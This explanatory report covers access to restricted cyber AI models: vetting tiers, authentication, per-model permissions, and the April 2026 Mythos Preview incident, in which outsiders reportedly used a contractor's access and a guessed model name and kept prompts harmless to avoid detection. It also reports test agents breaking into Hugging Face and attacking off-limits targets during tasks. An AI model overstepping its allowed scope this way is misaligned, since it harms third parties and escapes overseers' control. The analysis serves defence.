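# Who can reach a restricted cyber AI model: access paths, authentication, scoped credentials and monitoring

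## What a restricted cyber model is and what it means to reach one

A restricted cyber model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards against hacking requests, that its maker gives only to approved users. The main examples in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies sell general-purpose AI to the public but reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for security teams that have passed a review. Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model first to selected defenders through a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

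The review produces a list of approved organisations, but the list does not show who can use the model in practice. An approved organisation has administrators, contractors, automated programs and customers, and only some of them can send the model a request. In April 2026, people outside the approved group also reportedly used one such model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why makers restrict these models

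A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. Finding one is the first step in both repairing it and attacking it. Attackers use working attack code, called an exploit, and defenders may write one to prove that a flaw is real. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether the user is attacking or defending. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work.

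The problem became pressing when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Attackers would pay for the details of that attack, which maintainers need in order to fix the flaws.

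Anthropic restricted the model mainly to give the people who maintain important software time to patch it before similar abilities spread, which it expected to happen soon. It gave access to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations under the name Project Glasswing. Early results support the case for giving defenders access. Participants had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities by May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high-severity or critical, and 90.6% deserved the rating. Wider release had to wait for safeguards that could stop attackers without also stopping defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company knew of no developer that had built them.

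Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, objected in the same SiliconANGLE report that organisations cleared to use the model become high-value targets themselves. This is fair, although attackers would not need to break in at all if the model were generally released. The objection shows that restriction depends on how well each approved organisation secures its own access.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists misalignment as well as misuse among the risks of reduced safeguards, meaning that the model may do damage its user never asked for. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, describes the test that OpenAI built afterwards, which gives the model a hard assignment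 alongside easy targets that are off limits. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, the rate fell to zero. OpenAI nonetheless rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top cybersecurity tier in its risk framework, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small first group of customers to fears of what the model could do if misused.

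### What the maker withholds

A restricted cyber model is often much the same as a model the public already has, and the maker withholds only a setting. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to make its Mythos-class model broadly available with dual-use cyber work blocked. At OpenAI, an approved customer can send a request to GPT-6 Astra with or without reduced refusals.

Two layers of safeguards block requests. Screening programs outside the model inspect cyber-related requests and stop some of them, and the maker also trains the model to refuse certain tasks. OpenAI measured the effect of each layer in August 2026 with a set of requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the screening layer removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed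 95.0%.

OpenAI chose those requests to probe refusals on advanced tasks, so the low figures do not mean that removing the screening layer is useless for everyday defence. They do show that a user with "reduced safeguards" may be able to do slightly more than the public or far more, depending on the model and the tier.

Model names are therefore a poor guide to risk. According to Riley, the security lab Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long multistep tasks. An enterprise that looks only for accounts with "Cyber" in the model name could miss people using models that are nearly as capable. Conversely, an account that can select Mythos may not have reduced cyber safeguards, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists vetted life scientists among the model's users, through a separate programme.

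### The two main programmes in December 2026

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations the Mythos models, while the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October, Anthropic combined them into a single Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since 10 August 2026.

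The table summarizes the rules. The Anthropic rows follow Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page as of 2 December 2026, and the OpenAI rows follow OpenAI's Daybreak help page as of 30 November.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorized penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and exploit development |
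| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorized attack testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with reduced refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing and vulnerability research, with GPT-5.6-Cyber included |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Research with OpenAI's most capable cyber model |

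Anthropic also limits the number of users in its upper two tiers. Neither company removes every safeguard. Anthropic, for instance, forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in all three tiers and does not change its biology safeguards.

A user's tier does not always determine what they can do. Daybreak Blue on its own leaves GPT-6 Astra under standard safeguards. But a Blue user can get reduced refusals from Astra if their organisation also holds Red approval, even if it was obtained for a different team.

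These rules change quickly, so any rule without a date is worth checking again. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page said on 24 October that the company was not yet reviewing applications from customers who wanted to build the models into products. By 2 December it was accepting them for one class of defensive product. Stricter login and key rules for Defense Access take effect on 15 December.

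### Four kinds of reach

People say that someone "has access" to a model when they mean quite different things.

In the weakest sense, reaching a model means sending it prompts and reading its replies with the standard safeguards in place. Any paying customer can do this with a public model. The safeguards stop most of the dangerous work.

The main concern here is prompting the model with reduced safeguards, which is the kind of access the programmes above exist to control. The user still writes the instructions, but the model may now accept requests for exploit development or malware analysis.

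Others receive only the model's output. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, began running scans on Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. A customer selects a code repository and receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky because a malicious user needs direct access to steer the model. The argument about steering is sound, but the announcement does not measure how much lower the risk is. A list of unpatched flaws is also sensitive, so it should be protected even when its readers have no direct access to the model.

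The last kind of access is holding the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines. They need no account, so revoking a login doesn't stop them. Their requests don't pass through the maker's screening programs, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models and offer customers a hosted service, so theft of weights is a problem for the makers and their cloud hosts. An enterprise customer mostly has to worry about who can use its accounts.

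### One login from start to finish

Suppose an electricity company wants a security analyst to study malicious files with Claude Mythos 5.2. The company uses Claude Console, Anthropic's service for customers who connect their own software to its models, and the rules of 2 December 2026 apply.

A *principal* is a person, program or organisation that can hold permissions. The company, the analyst and a script that submits suspicious files to the model overnight are all principals.

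To apply for Defense Access, an administrator supplies the company's legal name, address and registration number, along with proof of their own identity. Anthropic then verifies the identities of the company and the applicant. This step is called *identity proofing*, and it usually happens once. The administrator can add colleagues later without a new application, so Anthropic's check does not cover everyone who will eventually use the model.

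After approval, the administrator still has to choose a workspace (a subdivision of the company's account) in Console, add the analyst to it and switch on Defense Access there.

The analyst now logs in with a password and a hardware key. Both are *credentials*, the things a caller presents to show which account is theirs. *Authentication* is the check that the caller controls those credentials. It ties the session to the analyst's account, but someone who had stolen both might also pass.

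Next the analyst asks the model to take apart a malicious file. *Authorization* is the decision about what an authenticated caller may do. It depends on whether the account belongs to a workspace with Defense Access and whether that tier covers the task, which it does for malware analysis. If the analyst asked for a new offensive tool instead, the request would belong to Red Team Access, and the safeguards should block it no matter how securely the analyst had logged in.

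The route just described is an *access path*, a chain of accounts, credentials, permissions and systems that leads from a principal to the model. Here it runs from the analyst's credentials to the Console account, then through the workspace and its Defense Access permission to Mythos. The overnight script has its own path, and so does anyone who can edit the script, since they can change what it sends. The *reachable set* is all the principals with at least one access path, approved or not.

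OpenAI's path to GPT-6 Cyber has more requirements. The organisation needs approval for Daybreak Red and separate approval for the model, and an owner of its account must enable Red for a particular project. The request must name GPT-6 Cyber as the model, include the Red setting and, by default, come from an approved network address. The Red setting doesn't grant access on its own. Each requirement can stop an outsider, but someone inside the organisation can change it.

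### Four test cases

The definition of an access path includes accounts, credentials, permissions and systems, but not other people's decisions. Most of the hard cases can be resolved by applying this distinction.

A client who hires a security firm and reads a report that the model helped to write cannot reach the model, because the firm's staff decide what to ask it and what to put in the report, and the client has no way to send it anything. Anthropic calls this arrangement a managed service and requires that the customer receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The staff themselves can reach the model. If they pasted the client's instructions into it without reading them, the client would in effect be prompting the model.

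A customer who types into a product that forwards the text to the model counts as reaching the model, because the software passes the text along without anyone deciding whether it should. This is true even if the customer has no account with the model's maker and does not know which model answers. The maker receives the request under the product's credential, so it may not be able to see the customer. Anthropic classes this as an unconstrained product and, as of 2 December, was not accepting applications for any. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to pass on their access in this way and refers them to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says approved firms can use that programme to build its cyber models into security products and services.

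A product that lets a customer start a scan but not write a prompt falls between these two. Anthropic treats it as constrained if the customer can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, in which case the customer counts as receiving output only. But this classification depends on the interface working as designed. The customer still supplies the code that the model reads, and text hidden in that code might influence what the model does. Before leaving the product's customers out of the inventory, whoever keeps it should ask for evidence that the product's maker has tested for this.

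An administrator who has never used the model but could grant themselves access also counts as someone who can reach it. They only need to add their own account to the workspace, which they can do without anyone's agreement. If a second person had to approve the change, the administrator could not reach the model alone. Similarly, Anthropic counts every organisation administrator in Claude Console towards the limited seats in Red Team and Specialized Access, whether or not they ever send a prompt. A log of past prompts would not include an administrator who has never used the model, so an enterprise has to look for them in its permission settings.

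## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

A private online group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. The group was not on Anthropic's list of approved organisations. It got in through the access of a member who did contract work testing Anthropic's models.

### Two weeks in April

On 7 April, Anthropic limited the model to members of Project Glasswing, such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Outsiders got in the same day, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private chat channel on Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. The members use bots to search sites such as GitHub, where programmers share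 code, for details that Anthropic and other developers have left unprotected, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length. The group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to the headline of Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

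The group used Mythos regularly for the next two weeks. It still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The next day, it confirmed the investigation to CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

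Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors in developing its models. A vendor environment is presumably the accounts and systems that one of these firms uses to work with the models. Bloomberg withheld the name of the firm that had given the contractor access, citing security reasons, but described the work as evaluating Anthropic's models. Glasswing partners had the different job of finding flaws in their own software, so someone who checked only the Glasswing list for weak points could have missed this route.

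### What the evidence supports

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming" unauthorized access, and that it had found no sign of activity beyond the vendor environment or in its own systems. Its statement did not confirm that outsiders had used the model, or give the method, the dates or the number of people.

The group gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model in April, but it cannot show when the group first got in or what the group had done since.

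The rest, including the 7 April start, the method and the claim that the group avoided hacking, depends on one person whom Bloomberg did not name. The excerpt on Slashdot shows that this person is the contractor whose access the group used. The contractor knows how the group got in but has an obvious reason to present the episode as harmless.

The source may also have had a reason to exaggerate. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), thought Anthropic's marketing had amounted to a challenge, like a hacking contest in which even a claim of access counts as success. This is a good reason to be cautious about the source's claim that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed that claim.

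News outlets also disagree about which credentials the group used. According to the Bloomberg text on Slashdot, the group relied on the contractor's access and on internet search tools common among security researchers. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also mention only the contractor's credentials. But Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) adds that the users exploited "shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorized contractors". An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify its account.

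Security Boulevard attributes its version to Bloomberg, but the long excerpt on Slashdot doesn't mention shared accounts or keys, so the simpler version is better supported. If the group also held other people's keys, cancelling one contractor's account would not end its access.

There appears to be no public account of what Anthropic's investigation found. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published in July, covers unrelated incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and broke into the systems of three organisations. It is easy to mistake for an account of the Mythos investigation because it also involves third-party evaluation environments.

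### A valid account and a guessable location

The group needed two things, one of which was the contractor's access. The contractor had obtained permission through contract work to use Anthropic models and related evaluation software, so nobody had to break a password or trick an employee to get that access.

The group also needed the model's location, which for a hosted model may be a web address or a model name inside the request. Companies often use a consistent format for these locations so that customers have less to change in their programs when a new model comes out, but this also makes the locations easier for outsiders to guess. According to Bloomberg's source, the group made "an educated guess" based on the format that Anthropic had used for other models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune had reported the model's existence before the announcement, after a security lapse exposed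 details of it in a publicly accessible database. The group may therefore have had time to prepare its guess.

Bloomberg's source said that details of the naming format leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI and works with several leading developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the breach to other hackers, and The Decoder describes the leaked information as publicly available, so the group apparently did not need to break into Mercor itself. It may not have needed the leak either, since someone who tested Anthropic's models for a living could have learned the format at work.

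The outsiders needed both a contractor's valid account and a correct guess at the model's location. Their success suggests that the system checked whether the caller had a valid account but not whether that account was approved for Mythos. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security made a similar point in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name".

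Another possibility is that the contractor's permissions covered Mythos, either by mistake or because the vendor was supposed to evaluate it. In that case the system did check for approval and found it, and the failure was that the contractor let other people in. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the contractor opening up the model to others after getting in. It is unclear how the others then sent their prompts.

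The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls, and calls the incident as much a vendor security failure as a failure by Anthropic. That is hard to judge without knowing which company's system decided whether to grant access. If the vendor handled the login but Anthropic's servers received the contractor's identity with each request, Anthropic could have refused those requests. If every request arrived under one credential for the whole vendor, only the vendor could tell the contractor from a colleague who had approval.

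### What each control would have done

The answer depends partly on which credentials the group used, so the table takes the two versions separately.

| Control | If the group used the contractor's own access | If it also used shared accounts or API keys |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger login | Would not have stopped the contractor, but might have kept some of the others out | Would have blocked borrowed passwords, but not copied keys |
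| Permission per model | Would have stopped the access, unless the contractor had approval for Mythos | Would have stopped it, unless one of those accounts had approval |
| Separate monitoring of the vendor | Would have recorded the access, and shortened it if someone had acted on an alert | The same, though the record might not have identified the person |
| Unguessable address | Would have delayed the access until the address leaked | The same, with no delay if a shared account already showed the address |

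The contractor would have got through a stronger login, such as a password plus a hardware key, because the account was theirs. They could then have typed prompts for their friends or let those friends use an open session. The hardware key would have helped if the contractor had only shared the password, because anyone else would have needed the key too.

No person logs in when a program uses an API key, so anyone with a copy can use the key until it expires or someone cancels it. Summer Fowler, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends short-lived credentials for this kind of vendor access. These would limit how long a stolen key worked, but would do little about a contractor who could log in every morning and get a new one.

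Per-model permissions would probably have stopped the access outright. The server keeps a separate list of approved accounts for each model and refuses everyone else, including people with valid accounts for other models. This works even when the caller knows where the model is. It would also have covered the other unreleased models, if the source's claim about them is true.

Such a list has to be in place before launch. The group got in on the first day, so a monthly or quarterly review of permissions would have come too late. A new model should start with nobody on its list, and an administrator should then add people one at a time. If it instead inherits the previous model's permissions, everyone who could test that model can use the new one as soon as it appears.

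Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argued more pessimistically in the same SiliconANGLE article that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail. He is right about rules that exist only in a contract, such as a promise not to share an account. But a check that a server runs on every request is part of the architecture, and the contractor could not have ignored it.

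Monitoring could not have prevented the first prompt, but at best it would have cut two weeks of use to a few hours. A system that searched prompts for signs of hacking would have found little, because the group reportedly stuck to harmless tasks to avoid notice. An alert on any use of Mythos by an account outside the approved list would have gone off however innocent the prompt was. Fowler likewise wants logs to show "what model they touched and why" as well as who got in.

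Separate monitoring of the vendor matters because a few extra users could easily go unnoticed in the heavy traffic of a new model's launch day, but would stand out more among the requests of a single contractor firm. Nobody has said publicly what monitoring Anthropic or the vendor had in April. The group still had access on 21 April, which suggests that nobody had acted on an alert by then, although Anthropic may have noticed and been watching.

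### Why a hidden address is not authorization

Anthropic could have put the model at an address that was impossible to guess, such as one containing a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits. Such a string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the group would have had to find the address somewhere.

This group looks for such details as a hobby, however. More than 50 organisations were to use Mythos Preview, and many of them would have had the address in their code, settings files, logs and support messages. If one of their programmers had posted a file containing it to GitHub by mistake, the group's bots might have found it. If the source is right about the Mercor breach, such details can also leak from a company that only works with the model's maker.

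An API key is also a secret string, but it counts as a control, unlike a secret address, because it belongs to one account. The server can look up what that account may do, record its requests and cancel the key without affecting anyone else. An address that all users share doesn't identify the caller, so to lock out one person, the provider would have to move the model and give everyone else the new address. People also take less care with addresses, which routinely turn up in browser histories and documentation.

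A provider could give each user a different secret address, check it against that user's permissions and cancel it when necessary. The address would then be a credential, and the check would control access.

Kyars (2026), in a blog post about the incident, compares the problem to a building where the wrong badge should not open a door even if the visitor knows where the door is. In April, the group had valid credentials and had worked out the model's location. Authorization determines whether those credentials give access to the model, and hiding the location does not replace that check. Hiding it can still delay outsiders, and their wrong guesses produce failed requests that may alert whoever is watching the logs.

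### No known attacks

According to Bloomberg's source, the group asked Mythos for things like simple websites, gave it no cybersecurity prompts, and wanted to play with new models rather than cause damage. None of the April coverage identified an attack or a victim.

This is only partly reassuring. The source also said the group chose such tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic, so it may have held back partly for fear of being caught. The screenshots and demonstration could not show everything the group typed over two weeks. Complete request logs could, but neither Anthropic nor the vendor appears to have published anything from them.

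Even if the source's account is entirely true, the restriction failed, because people Anthropic had not chosen were able to prompt the model. A criminal with the same contractor's help could have used the same route to ask for exploits. The model might well have provided them, since Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it considered good enough for a wider release. The Next Web argued that good intentions are not a reliable safeguard for a model that can write working attacks.

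None of the reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic or the vendor could end the group's access by cancelling every account and key it used.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The April incident is weak evidence for this, because the group had a willing contractor and a foreign government would have had to recruit or hack one. A government could do that, though, and would have had many people to target. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to the model, which he thought made a leak almost inevitable.

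## Why a short list of approved organisations can still mean broad access

Lindner's figure of thousands of people may be consistent with a list of about 50 organisations, because an organisation on the list can have one user or several hundred.

### The argument and its unstated premises

The argument that a short list keeps a model in few hands needs three premises, though people usually state only the first:

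1. The maker has approved few organisations.
2. Each organisation lets few people use the model.
3. Nobody else can use those people's accounts or get an account of their own.

If all three are true, few people can use the model. A list of approved organisations is evidence only for the first.

In Anthropic's programme, an "organisation" is an account. According to Anthropic, a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account are separate organisations and need separate applications, so a count of organisations can include the same company twice.

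A single name on the list can also stand for a large group of businesses, and the list doesn't show who is behind it. SK Telecom, a South Korean member of Project Glasswing, alarmed US officials because of its alleged ties to China, according to heise's *Anthropic*, which relays a Wired report. The company denies improper ties, and its mobile business recently earned almost nothing in China. But sister companies do business there, and SK Telecom has run a joint venture with the state-owned China Unicom for more than twenty years. None of this is evidence that anyone in China used Mythos.

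A few approved organisations can have many users between them, because large companies spread security work across many people. Anthropic advises customers to give Defense Access to most of the security team, and to developers and other employees whose work relates to security, which at a software company could include most of the engineers.

Accounts don't reliably limit access either. Administrators can add users, including themselves, and users can share a login or leave a key where others will find it. In April, a whole group apparently got in through one contractor's access.

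### From 50 organisations to 200

Accounts of the April launch give different numbers of partners. Anthropic listed 12 launch partners, including itself. The other 11 and the "over 40" further organisations make at least 52, which Anthropic later rounded to 50. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives 40, probably from the "over 40", but the article includes in that group Microsoft, Apple and Google, which Anthropic had listed separately.

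Lindner's estimate applied to those 40 companies, which would need an average of 50 users each to reach even 2,000 people. That is easy to believe of Microsoft or Google, but harder of a small open-source foundation. The estimate is the judgement of someone with 25 years in the industry, and Anthropic does not appear to have published an actual count. Lindner also expected the risk of a leak to rise with each organisation Anthropic added.

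On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems, which brought the total to about 200. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that each member had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, so some of the 200 may have had to wait. But Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access in early June.

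In October, Anthropic merged its two schemes, which opened Mythos to a much larger pool of applicants, including individuals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Few organisations were approved in April, but that may no longer be true.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a programme has 200 organisations with 50 users each, or 10,000 people, and each user has a 0.1% chance per year of losing a credential to an outsider or sharing access with one. These small individual risks would add up to an average of about 10 cases a year.

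Each user has a 99.9% chance of going a year without such a leak. If leaks are independent across users, the chance that all 10,000 users do so is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 99.995%, and the expected number is about ten a year.

A smaller programme with 20 organisations and 25 users at each has 500 people. At the same rate, it would have about a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year and would average one every two years. If the true rate were ten times lower, the annual chance would be about 63% for the large programme and 5% for the small one.

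Users are independent if one user's leak doesn't make another's more likely. Real users are not independent, because colleagues often share a login system or password store, and one break-in can expose many of them. The table compares independent users with the opposite extreme, in which each organisation has a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing all its users at once and no other leaks occur.

| Programme | Chance of at least one leak if users are independent | Chance if each organisation's users fail together | Expected number of exposed users per year, in both cases |
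|---|---|---|---|
| 200 organisations, 50 users each | 99.995% | 18% | 10 |
| 20 organisations, 25 users each | 39% | 2% | 0.5 |

When shared weaknesses cause colleagues to fail together, leaks become much rarer, but each one in the larger programme exposes 50 accounts. The lower chance of a leak therefore doesn't mean that shared weaknesses make a programme safer.

Organisations can also share weaknesses. Suppose they all used the same login service, and a flaw in it had a 5% chance each year of exposing every customer. Cutting the list from 200 organisations to 20 would reduce the number of exposed users, but the yearly chance of exposure would still be 5%.

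### The limits on users

Anthropic allows each organisation up to 75 users with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access, its two upper tiers. If each user carried an independent 0.1% chance of a leak per year (an invented rate), the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 7% for a full Red Team group and 2.5% for a full Specialized group.

Defense Access has no default user limit for organisations. At the same rate, an organisation with 1,000 users would have a 63% chance of a leak. This tier has stricter safeguards, so a leak would do less damage than one from a Red Team account, but all three tiers include Mythos.

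The rules for adding people also differ by tier. In the upper tiers, administrators can add only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Claude Console, every workspace loses the programme's access until the number is back within the limit. A Defense Access administrator, by contrast, can add any colleague who meets the tier's security requirements.

On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user, and the customer cannot restrict it to some of them. If a company with 60 people on a Team plan applies because its two security engineers need the model, the other 58 people get the same access, as does anyone who joins the plan later. A company that wants to avoid this can apply from an Enterprise or Console account, where an administrator assigns access by role or workspace.

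These limits have two weaknesses. They apply to each organisation, so 100 organisations with full Red Team groups would have 7,500 users in total. They also apply to accounts rather than people, so two testers who share a login take up one seat. A team that has filled all 75 seats has a reason to share logins.

### The US order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer cyber safeguards, to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

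Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

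The order was hard to apply using approval by organisation because it distinguished people by nationality. Anthropic knew that Cisco was an approved partner, but could not tell from that which Cisco engineers were US citizens. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic could not have checked all of Fable 5's users overnight, because it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 is a better test of what Anthropic knew about its users, because only selected partners had it. Given a few weeks, Anthropic might have collected each user's nationality from those partners, but the order took effect immediately. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could not tell one account from another. It may have known exactly which accounts were using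 Mythos 5 but not the nationality of each user, which the order required it to know.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's order treated remote use of a model as an export, even though the user never receives a copy. This legal theory was new, and the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three earlier opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

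The shutdown order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some early partners kept the older Mythos Preview. Dragos, which secures industrial systems, and Cisco both confirmed this, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had full access to the preview by 17 June.

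The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The order did not name the preview, so its terms don't explain why an EU agency would lose that model while US companies kept it. ENISA may have been using a newer version. Anthropic declined to comment. An enterprise that checked only whether Mythos 5 was off could have missed staff who were still using its predecessor.

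Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions "and their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government had first tried to exclude individuals, but it was now approving organisations again, along with however many foreign staff each one employed.

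The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. International Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked out their access with the government. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and the department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to DW.

Another such order could apply to customers as well as the model's maker. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that use AI to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. Employers can often do this more easily because they already hold staff records. Some can already restrict access by location. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, for example, cut off their Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, reportedly to comply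 with Anthropic's terms of use. But blocking an office would not satisfy an order based on nationality, which would also cover a Canadian working in Texas.

### The case for giving more defenders access

The main objection to limiting risk by approving as few users as possible is that attackers need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to protect a vast amount of software that many organisations maintain. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. For most of the partners it added that month, it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

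The benefits of a short list also shrink as other models catch up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, some perhaps without safeguards. In a British and American government test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 was well behind, but anyone can download its weights, so a list of approved users can't keep it from attackers.

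More than 100 security experts and company leaders made a similar case against the June order, telling the government that it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The shutdown also interrupted security teams that had only begun to experiment with the new models, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the cooperation that a shared crisis would require.

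People can easily overstate how much defenders lose without such a model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry about allies losing access, point out that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. A hospital with default passwords and unpatched servers has simpler problems to fix first. The argument for access is much stronger for maintainers of widely used software, because one patch from them can protect millions of users.

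In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta, members of the US House asked for a plan to expand "controlled defensive access" for trusted defenders. The phrase combines two choices that a model's maker can make separately: how many people to admit, and how well it can trace each request to a person and cut that person off. If a programme admits only 20 organisations but each shares one key among 25 people, nobody can tell from the key alone who sent a request. A much larger programme could give each of its 10,000 users a separate login and record their employer.

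In the invented example, the large programme would match the small one's 39% chance of a leak if each user's yearly risk fell twentyfold, from 0.1% to 0.005%. There is no evidence that individual logins alone would achieve this. They would help more after a leak, because the provider could cancel one account without shutting out everyone else.

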